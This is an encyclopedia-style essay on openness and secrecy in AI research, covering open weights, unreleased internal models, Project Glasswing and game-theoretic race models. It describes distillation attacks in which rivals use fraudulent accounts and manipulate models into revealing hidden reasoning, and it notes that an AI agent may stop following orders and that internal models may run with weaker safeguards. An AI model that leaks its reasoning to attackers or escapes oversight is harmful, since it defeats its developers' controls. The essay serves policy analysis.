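# Openness and competition in AI research, and the regulation of unreleased AI advances

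## What can be open or closed in AI research

Openness in AI research is the degree to which a developer shares what it has made or learned with people outside its organisation. A developer can publish a method, sell access to a model, or keep either for its own staff. The choice affects what other scientists can build on, what criminals can misuse and how far the developer stays ahead of its rivals. For years people argued mostly about whether to publish papers and code. Since about 2025 they have also argued about whether governments should regulate models and methods that a company never releases. Companies that train frontier models (general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time) now use some of them internally before selling them, and are not obliged to sell them at all.

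### The things a developer can share

A developer trains a language model by running a program that goes through an enormous body of text and gradually adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change its behaviour with further training.

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Bostrom knew of no earlier academic work on openness in AI, and his division is still a good place to start. "Science" means the algorithms and insights that come out of research. Safety techniques are ways of making a model do what its designers intend. Capabilities are what a model can do, which developers usually report as scores on benchmarks (standard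 tests). Goals are what an organisation is trying to build.

Each of these comes in degrees. Bostrom pointed out that a very open laboratory could run webcams and microphones all day so that outsiders could listen in on research conversations, or lend its employees to other groups working on similar problems. No company did anything like this. Some ideas also spread whether or not the developer wants them to, because staff and interns take them along when they change jobs. A company can also be open about a method while still owning it, since a patent makes the method public but lets the holder stop others from using it. Giving up secrecy and giving up patents are therefore different decisions.

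Bostrom's list leaves out model weights, which matters more now than it did in 2017. Bostrom reasoned that if every developer had the same algorithms and code, the remaining differences between them would come mainly from computing power and data. Weights are produced by using computing power and data in training, so a developer that publishes them shares part of what Bostrom expected to stay scarce. If it publishes only the training code, very few organisations can afford to run it.

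In *Clopen AI* (2016), the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna drew a coarser distinction, between technical information (papers, data, code) and strategic information (goals, forecasts, who sits on the ethics board). She thought papers and data safer to share than code, because it is hard to rebuild a working system from a paper alone. She also suggested that a developer could publish the code that defines a system's aim and withhold the code that does the optimising, so that the public could judge the aim without being able to run the system. That split fits today's language models poorly, because much of what they end up pursuing comes from their training data and is stored in the weights, where nobody can simply read it. Her broader point, that a developer can decide separately about each item, has held up well.

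### Three cases compared

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models from August 2025. With most frontier models, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers, and customers send requests through a website or an API (an interface that lets other programs use the model). OpenAI took a third approach in its October 2026 mathematics release, giving the public a model's work but not access to the model.

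| | Open-weight model (gpt-oss) | Model sold through an interface | OpenAI's mathematics release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone can download them | The developer keeps them | OpenAI keeps them |
| Who can use the model | Anyone with the hardware | Customers, on the developer's terms | OpenAI |
| Training data | OpenAI keeps it | The developer usually keeps it | OpenAI keeps it |
| How outsiders judge capability | Published scores and their own tests | Published scores and their own tests, within the terms of use | The published proofs and a count of problems tried |
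| Control after release | OpenAI cannot add safeguards or withdraw the model | The developer can add safeguards or cut off a customer | OpenAI keeps full control of the model and none over the published papers |

The first two columns differ most in the bottom row. In its documentation for gpt-oss, OpenAI warned that determined attackers could retrain the models to get around their refusals, and that the company could not then revoke access. OpenAI also called the document a "model card" instead of the usual "system card". A system card describes a model together with the filters and monitoring that the developer runs around it. With open weights, other people build that surrounding system, if anyone does.

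On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts reporting solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9 percent of the problems. To judge the model's ability, outsiders need to know how many problems it attempted, since results on 372 of 400 problems would suggest a much more capable model than results on 372 of 40,000.

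According to *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI also published ten summaries of the model's reasoning and versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. Its published estimate is that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

Mathematics suits this kind of release unusually well, because a reader can check a proof without having the model's weights or knowing anything about its author. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error broke the argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. But the proofs show only a minimum level of ability in one subject. They don't show how good the model is at breaking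 into computers or designing its own successor, which a regulator would probably ask about first.

OpenAI had taken advice on the release from AGMAI, a group of nine mathematicians, including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The members take no payment from AI companies. OpenAI had first approached some of them about an external advisory board, but they decided to form an independent group instead, and OpenAI agreed. A week before the release, after a survey of mathematicians drew more than 600 replies, the group published its recommendations in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). It recommended disclosing the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for each result. It also recommended putting the papers in a repository that no AI company controls.

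OpenAI did part of this. It released ten reasoning summaries for 722 papers, far fewer than one per result. It put the papers in its own repository on the code-hosting site GitHub, though it said it was looking at community-run alternatives.

The larger disagreement was over the model. AGMAI asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models, and Constantin quotes its warning of "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". OpenAI argued that testing internal models on mathematics speeds up the development of tools for scientists, and said it was working to release this model responsibly. Better documentation of the papers wouldn't settle this, because a mathematician who has every proof and every prompt still can't ask the model a new question.

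### From training run to release

A frontier model passes through several stages before customers can use it. The developer first trains the model, which can take months, and saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Outsiders normally see none of this, apart from indirect signs such as a new data centre. Staff then test some of the checkpoints for useful and dangerous skills, and train the model further so that it follows instructions and refuses certain requests. The developer may bring in outside testers at this stage, usually under a confidentiality agreement, so the public reads about their findings at release, if at all. Employees start using the model in their own work during this stage or after it. Finally, the developer releases the model with a system card and benchmark scores, and anyone can try it.

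OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed this path in 2026, and two of the dates are public. Around the start of August, the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from what it described as an internal version of Astra, its next major model. Generating the text needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the prices OpenAI charged for Sol, another of its models. People then wrote the manuscripts with the same model's help, and the model produced the Lean proofs. OpenAI released Astra in early September, as Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported. For about five weeks, outsiders knew the model existed and could read ten samples of its work, but could not use it. OpenAI's own use began before the August publication, because the results had to be produced and written up first.

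The version of a model that a company uses internally may differ from the version it sells. Developers often keep training a model after they start using it, and they add safeguards before release, so the model announced in August may be a different checkpoint from the one sold in September.

OpenAI had shown the work of unreleased models before. In July 2025 an experimental model solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Alexander Wei of OpenAI published the solutions and said the company did not plan to release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months (*OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, 2025). OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems in February 2026. In both cases the company chose the timing and the subject.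 In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison quoted an OpenAI researcher who wrote that people at a frontier laboratory usually know what the best models can do "months before anyone else".

Internal deployment means making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. This definition comes from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), the standard account of the subject, by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo Research expected such a system to differ from a product in three ways. It may have weaker safeguards, it may have permission to change the company's code and run commands on the company's machines, and the company may give it work that no customer would, above all AI research.

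That last use is automated AI R&D, in which AI does the research and engineering that produce better AI. Apollo Research described a possible loop in which a company uses its best internal model for research, the research yields a more capable model, and the company uses that model for the next round. This is usually called recursive self-improvement when each generation does much of the work of building the next. None of the steps requires a release, so a company could repeat the loop several times while its public products stayed the same. Outsiders would learn of it only if the company told them, an employee talked or a law required disclosure.

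### How publication norms changed

In the mid-2010s, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code, as Bostrom noted at the time. The companies allowed this partly because able young researchers wanted a public record of their skill, and a company that forbade publication would have struggled to hire them.

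OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015 and promised more openness than most labs. In its founding announcement, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Elon Musk, one of the founders, argued that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI".

The first well-known retreat from openness came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its day. OpenAI published the paper and a small version of the model but held back the largest one, citing the risk that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, an approach researchers now call staged release. By November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

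OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, gave detailed test results but left out the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computation, the make-up of the data and the training method. The company cited safety and competition as its reasons. In 2019, when it initially withheld the full GPT-2 model, it had cited the risk of misuse.

Google's reason was more plainly commercial. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, who had long led the company's AI work, had told staff to share papers only after the research had become a product. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. By contrast, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, along with a paper on how it had trained the model. Chinese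 laboratories now make the best open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by some months.

### What leading developers publish now

In the most detailed regular survey, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a team from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their main models and how they build them (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The average was 40 out of 100, with IBM first and xAI and Midjourney last, according to aicatnews' summary of the index. The average was 37 in the first edition, in October 2023, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), and 58 in 2024, according to FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026).

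The fall from 58 to 40 probably overstates how much companies closed up. The team changed the indicators between the two editions and made several harder to meet, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). It also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. Participation was also uneven. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own reports, while the researchers had to compile reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The leading laboratories withhold the size of the training data, the number of weights and the cost of the computation, according to FoxxeLabs. These are largely the details that OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report.

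A newer survey, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), examined how 13 organisations document the effects of their models in use. It found that progress was uneven and that developers increasingly share information privately, which voluntary commitments and recent laws encourage. A government may therefore know more about a model than these public scores suggest. Neither survey reveals much about unreleased models. Partnership on AI studied effects after release, and the index scored products such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, so a company could earn full marks on either while withholding a much stronger model.

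## What publication does for progress, rivals and misuse

Publishing a result lets other scientists use it without repeating the work. It also helps competitors catch up, and criminals can read it too. These effects are hard to separate because one person's use of an algorithm doesn't limit anyone else's (economists call knowledge a non-rival good for this reason), and copying it costs almost nothing.

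### Building on earlier work

Bostrom expected openness to do some good in the short term by spreading existing techniques to more users. He thought the effect would be small because so much AI research was already public in 2017. Developers now withhold far more, so publishing a withheld method would probably make a larger difference than he expected.

Two studies by economists suggest that secrecy holds back later work. Heidi Williams studied the human genome, which a private company, Celera, and the publicly funded Human Genome Project raced to sequence. Celera let people look at its gene sequences but charged firms that wanted to develop products from them. Its hold on a gene ended when the public project sequenced that gene too, so Williams could compare genes that Celera had held for a while with genes that were public from the start. Scientists later did less research on Celera's genes,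 and companies developed fewer diagnostic tests from them. Daniel Gross studied the Second World War, when the US patent office ordered many inventors to keep their applications secret. The orders kept inventions out of view but also held back later inventions that would have built on them.

Both studies suggest that withholding an AI method slows down the people who would have built on it, but they are a weaker guide to how much. An AI company can rarely keep an idea to itself for as long as a wartime secrecy order lasted, because researchers change jobs and rivals work on the same problems. A company can also use a secret training method immediately on its own next model, so research may speed up inside the company while it slows outside. Williams and Gross measured how much later work people did. More work on gene tests is plainly welcome, but people disagree about whether faster AI research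 is desirable.

Secrecy also helps pay for research. Some economists, going back to Joseph Schumpeter, have argued that a firm needs a period of monopoly to earn back what it spent on a new idea. A law that forced every company to publish would spread existing methods faster but could shrink the budgets that produce new ones. But it would also save firms from duplicating each other's work and haggling over patents, and Bostrom could not tell which effect would be larger.

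He was more confident about the effects of a single laboratory choosing to publish more than its commercial interest requires, because that choice leaves other firms' incentives mostly unchanged. He thought it would probably speed up progress, especially in theoretical work and production methods. But he also cited Gilles Saint-Paul's model of economic growth, in which free inventions crowd out so much commercial research that overall growth slows. The evidence that voluntary publication helps science is therefore weaker support for compulsory publication than it looks.

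Open weights help people who could never afford to train a large model. CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, reviewed open weights after a White House order of October 2023 asked for advice on them. It pointed out that academics and small firms can adapt an open model to a special purpose on their own hardware. But many of them lack the data or computing power to do much with it, and when customers switch to free models, developers lose revenue that would have paid for training new ones.

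### Why companies publish and why they stop

A company that gives away an idea can still profit from it. Bostrom listed several ways this can happen besides easier recruitment. Doing original research keeps a firm's staff skilled enough to understand and use what other groups discover, an ability economists call absorptive capacity. Publication lets managers compare in-house work with outside standards. Copying takes time, so the originator gets a head start even without a patent. A firm may also own something that becomes more valuable when it applies the idea. Bostrom's example is a mining company that invents a way to reach its own difficult ore deposits and gains even if other mining companies copy it.

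Something similar probably explains why Amazon released an open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. Amazon rents out computers and designs its own chips, so it can earn money when customers run a model, whoever made it. Lambert (2026) suggested in *Podcast #21* that Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia are both trying to turn models into a cheap commodity. He added that Amazon's chief executive had told investors that customers wanted a good open model and worried about depending on China. Ergo isn't entirely free, since its licence requires some users to share revenue.

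OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, mainly sell access to models, so publishing a training method helps their competitors. A head start is also worth less when rivals copy quickly. Recruitment still gives these companies a reason to publish, but probably a weaker one than in 2017, because researchers who dislike secrecy have fewer alternatives when most large employers withhold their best work.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

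Analysts usually measure the gap between open-weight and leading closed models in months. They take an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many benchmarks, find the most recent leading closed model it beats, and count back to that model's release. Lambert reported that Ergo scored about 38 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored in the low 40s. Sebastian Raschka used that firm's scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) to calculate that Kimi was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models and Ergo about six. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity skills alone at six to seven months.

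When a company doesn't publish a model's weights, it delays the point at which that level of ability is freely available by perhaps three to seven months. This estimate starts from the closed model's release, so if the company used the model internally for some months first, open-weight developers are that much further behind the best model in existence.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival that can't download a model can still ask it questions and train a weaker model on the answers, which is called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The dispute is over companies that distill someone else's model without permission.

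The copying firm often gets access through resellers who run thousands of fraudulent accounts. It then sends huge numbers of prompts aimed at a particular skill, such as coding. It can train its own model on the answers, or it can have the stronger model grade the weaker model's attempts and use the grades as the reward in further training. The most valuable material is the reasoning, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. Developers usually hide this text from customers because it shows how the model reached its answer, which makes the skill easier to reproduce.

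In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

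The accusations grew over the year. By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories, and US agencies accused six Chinese companies that month. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarises a report in The Hacker News, puts a single campaign by Alibaba at 151 million exchanges.

Nobody seems to know how much of China's progress came from distillation. The disclosures do not measure it, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) pointed out. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argued that policymakers should find this out before they restrict models. Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese laboratories' advances depended "in significant part" on American models, and it used the claim to defend US limits on chip exports,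 which it already supported. The number of exchanges is good evidence that these firms thought distillation was worth a lot of effort, but much weaker evidence of what they gained.

Both American companies report that they have made copying harder. Early evidence reported in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that new methods cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes a campaign whose operators manipulated the company's models into repeating their hidden reasoning, without breaking any encryption.

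OpenAI followed this in November with *Combatting adversarial distillation*. According to a summary by the software developer Andrew O'Shei, one type of attack on the hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI also found that models trained on exact reasoning learned coding and defensive security work better than models trained on summaries. But O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objected to hiding the reasoning. He argued that customers pay for it and that it is often where they can first see that an AI agent has stopped following orders.

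Distillation gives a developer another reason to keep its best model internal. Outsiders cannot prompt an unreleased model, so they cannot distil it, whereas selling access lets customers copy some of the model's ability from its answers. Both companies also call distillation a safety problem. Anthropic is concerned that firms will copy a model's skills and release them without comparable safeguards.

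### Whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more

Someone who reads about a weakness may exploit it or repair it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked whether a given publication helps attackers or defenders more. The answer depends on whether attackers would have learned the same thing anyway, whether each side has the skill to use it, whether a defence exists, and how fast defenders can put that defence in place.

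People who work in computer security have settled on a timetable for disclosing flaws. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the people who maintain the software, then publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one is ready sooner. This works fairly well because one maintainer can write one patch and send it to every user.

Advance notice helps much less in biology. Bostrom imagined a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and prohibitively expensive to guard against. Giving 90 days' notice before publishing instructions for making it would do little good, because developing a vaccine usually takes far longer and health workers would then have to vaccinate people one at a time. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against simply adopting the habits of computer security for a related reason: many harmful uses of AI exploit weaknesses in people and institutions,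 which nobody can fix quickly.

General-purpose models make the choice harder, because the same weights can hold knowledge about both software and pathogens. Publishing them to help people defend software may also help someone who wants to make a pathogen. Training the model to refuse harmful requests doesn't solve this when the weights are public, as OpenAI warned about gpt-oss.

### Project Glasswing

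Anthropic took a middle course between releasing and withholding Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it would give the unreleased model to organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The programme, Project Glasswing, aimed to let defenders repair their software before attackers had anything comparable.

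Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic explained that no company, itself included, had good enough safeguards to offer such a model to the public.

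Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports. The table shows how many findings got through each stage. The May figures for reports and patches come from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the November figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard, as reported in *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026).

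| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by Anthropic's models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from about 6 percent to 12 percent, but fewer than 2 percent of all findings had led to a patch by November.

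VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts the result lower still, at 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has some stake in the argument. Cornelißen found that VulnCheck's count covers only flaws that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, while the dashboard also includes patches from maintainers who never replied to the report. Patrick Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's analysis, had recorded the dashboard's figure as 421 in September. By the dashboard's count, maintainers patched about 200 flaws in the two months when VulnCheck counted 15.

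VulnCheck's case is stronger on the quality of the findings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, spent hours on five supposedly confirmed flaws and ended up with one, of low severity. Anthropic's figure that 94.2 percent of findings are real covers only the 6,376 that outside firms have checked, about 17 percent of the total.

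Checking AI bug findings carefully before contacting a maintainer helps, but it limits how many get reported. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects.

Outsiders can't judge the whole programme from these numbers, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own products without announcing where they found them. Glasswing may well have done the most good through these fixes. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), partly supports him. It found that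 Mythos's practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear, but that its ability to exploit them was a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend.

VulnCheck also reported that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that it could trace to Anthropic, and concluded that the company had exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if giving defenders a head start had worked, so it is weak evidence of exaggeration.

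The head start was fairly short. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. By late May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The release's safety therefore depended largely on the new model's safeguards, which passed some requests to a weaker model. Nobody can rely on such safeguards once a comparable open-weight model appears, and Epoch AI's estimate suggests this takes roughly half a year. A restricted release gives defenders about that long, and it helps them only to the extent that they write and install patches in that time.

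### Bostrom's assessment and the dispute over open weights

Bostrom concluded that almost any increase in openness looks good in the near term, because useful technology reaches more people sooner. He was much less sure about the long term, where he asked whether openness would help people keep very advanced AI under control and whether those in charge of such AI would use it for the common good.

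His answer depended on the kind of information. He thought developers should share safety techniques almost without reservation, and he favoured letting outsiders contribute to safety research, since people fool themselves more easily about their system's safety than about its performance. He generally welcomed openness about goals and governance, because competitors who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners. Openness about capabilities helps governments and the public prepare, though it may intensify a race.

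He worried most about science and source code. A leading developer might need six months to build and test a way of controlling its new system. If everyone has the same algorithms, somebody less careful will probably overtake it in that time. By the recent estimates, if the closed developers stopped at the level of their public models and the makers of Kimi kept up their pace, an open-weight model would catch up after about three months. This assumes that the open-weight developers don't depend much on distilling closed models. If they do, they would slow down as well, which is one reason to find out how much distillation contributes.

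However, openness makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. How to weigh these considerations depends partly on whose interests count. Almost 1 percent of the people alive die each year, so someone who gives priority to people alive today has a strong reason to want the benefits of AI early. Someone who counts future generations equally will care more about avoiding a permanent catastrophe. On that view, Bostrom judged the effects of closer competition to be negative overall.

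A developer that publishes freely now but keeps the option of stopping once AI becomes dangerous enough can't credibly promise to share advanced AI, and the hope of such sharing is one of the main reasons to want openness. Bostrom saw the appeal of this approach as a compromise, since information released early would have spread widely by the time AI became that dangerous.

A developer can't take back open weights after releasing them. For supporters, that is much of the appeal, because users can inspect the model, adapt it and keep running it whatever the developer later decides, without relying on a handful of companies. CSET noted that outsiders can also find and repair faults that the developer missed, and quoted the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who called the benefits of open platforms "overwhelming". Opponents reply that the developer can't correct a mistake. If someone discovers a dangerous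 use a year after release, every copy can still be used that way. CSET also quoted the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, which accepted that open-sourcing had usually done good but argued that the risks could outweigh the benefits for some highly capable future models.

The two sides disagree more in general than they need to about any particular model. Releasing a model openly adds little danger if defenders can patch against its worst uses, or if an equally capable open model is already available. In those cases, the benefits to science and independent users probably outweigh the danger. They probably don't for the first open model that could substantially help an amateur make a pathogen, because defenders won't be able to patch against that use and even a six-month delay is valuable.

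## When knowing a rival's progress makes a race more dangerous

A developer can disclose how capable its AI is without explaining how the AI was built. Bostrom noted that in one simple model, this kind of openness makes a race more dangerous on average, even if rivals learn nothing that helps them build AI. The model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which imagines several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, each able to go faster by taking fewer precautions. In this model, the race is safest when no team knows how good any team is, including itself. Later work shows that this result depends on some fairly special assumptions, and that changing them can reverse it.

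### How the model works

Each team has a capability, c, which measures how good it is at building AI. Capabilities are random, with every value between zero and some maximum equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Its score is c − s, so adding one unit of safety lowers the score as much as losing one unit of capability. The team with the highest score wins and switches on its AI, which works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

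A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. The team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

These units are easier to picture as time. If full precautions take ten months, a team that is two months ahead has a lead of 0.2. If that team spends five months on precautions, its safety level is 0.5.

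Armstrong and colleagues compared three conditions. With no information, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. With private information, each team knows only its own. With public information, every team knows everyone's. In 2013 they thought the first condition was close to reality, because research groups knew what staff and resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. That condition fits today's frontier developers less well, since they test their own models constantly.

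In each condition, the authors looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

### Two teams that can see each other

In a race between two teams with public information, the leader has a capability advantage of D and chooses safety level s. The follower can therefore win only by choosing a safety level below s − D. Its best attempt is to go just below that level, which gives it a probability of about s − D of succeeding safely.

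The follower could also let the leader win. The leader then succeeds safely with probability s, which the follower values at (1 − e) × s. So the follower gains by undercutting only if

s − D > (1 − e) × s.

Subtracting (1 − e) × s from both sides and adding D gives e × s > D, or s > D/e. The highest safety level at which the leader stays ahead is therefore D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1. A lower level would only make the leader's AI more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule.

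With D = 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. In the ten-month example, the leader spends its two-month lead on precautions and skips the other eight months of precautions.

With the same lead and e = 0.4, the safety level rises to 0.5. To win, the follower would have to cut its safety level to 0.3, giving it a 30 percent chance of a success worth 1. If it holds back, it has a 50 percent chance of an outcome worth 0.6. Both options are worth 0.3, so it gains nothing by undercutting. The leader can spend five months on precautions with only a two-month lead because its rival doesn't much mind losing.

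The rule is bleakest when the teams are level. Then D is zero, and with any enmity at all neither team takes precautions.

### More teams, more enmity and more information

Armstrong and colleagues compared the three conditions by averaging the risk over all the capabilities that teams might have. The table shows the chance of disaster in four cases, calculated from their formulas. The higher the maximum capability, the more skill matters relative to corner-cutting in deciding who wins.

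| Teams | Maximum capability | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

More enmity never lowers the risk. More teams usually raise it, but they can lower it under private information, when teams can't see their rivals. For example, if enmity is 0.5 and the maximum capability is 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. This is because only weak teams take chances under private information, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

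The table contains zeros because teams don't know whether cutting corners would help them. In the first row, a team that lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point. But it also adds a one percent risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so the team has no reason to reduce safety.

Learning a rival's capability can raise or lower the leader's safety level. In the first row, a leader with a capability of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.5 if it can't see its rival's capability. If it learns that the rival is at 0.8, it drops to 0.2, and if the rival is at 0.2, it rises to 0.8. On average, the increases and decreases cancel out for this leader. A leader with the maximum capability of 2 already takes full precautions when it can't see its rival. Learning that the rival is far behind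 can't raise its safety level any further, but learning that the rival is close lowers it, so its average safety level falls to 0.75. This is why public information is worse in the first row.

The last row shows the opposite. When enmity is mild and differences in capability are small, a follower can see how much safety it would have to give up to win, and often that isn't worth it. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested that teams share more when capability matters little and enmity is low, and keep their knowledge to themselves when either is high. They added that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust teams would need for any agreement to slow down.

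### Races in which luck matters

In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If k₁ and k₂ are the two scores, the chance that the first team wins is

exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)).

The parameter m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 0, each competitor is equally likely to win. As m grows without limit, the competitor with the higher score becomes certain to win, and the D/e rule applies again.

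In the model, public information is riskier than private information only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that luck plays little part in who wins. In the main example, with a maximum capability of 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, this happens when decisiveness (m) is above about 6. Below that, it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities. When luck plays a large part, a small cut in safety no longer turns a likely defeat into a certain win, so closely matched teams have less reason to undercut each other on safety. The no-information condition is at least as safe as private information at every level of luck.

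At m = 6, a team whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65 percent of the time. If full precautions take ten months, a one-month lead therefore multiplies the odds of winning by 1.8. Competition between AI companies may well be less decisive than this, because customers can switch to a better model later. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, used a figure at which a one-year lead multiplies the odds by only 2.5. But he chose it to make his simulated labs race at an assumed speed, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that hype about rapid, certain progress can also make a race more dangerous, by persuading participants that a small lead will decide it.

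They illustrated the model with four cases from the Cold War:

| | Rival believed to be close | Rival believed to be far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities hidden** | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | US–Soviet missile race: high risk |
| **Capabilities public** | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

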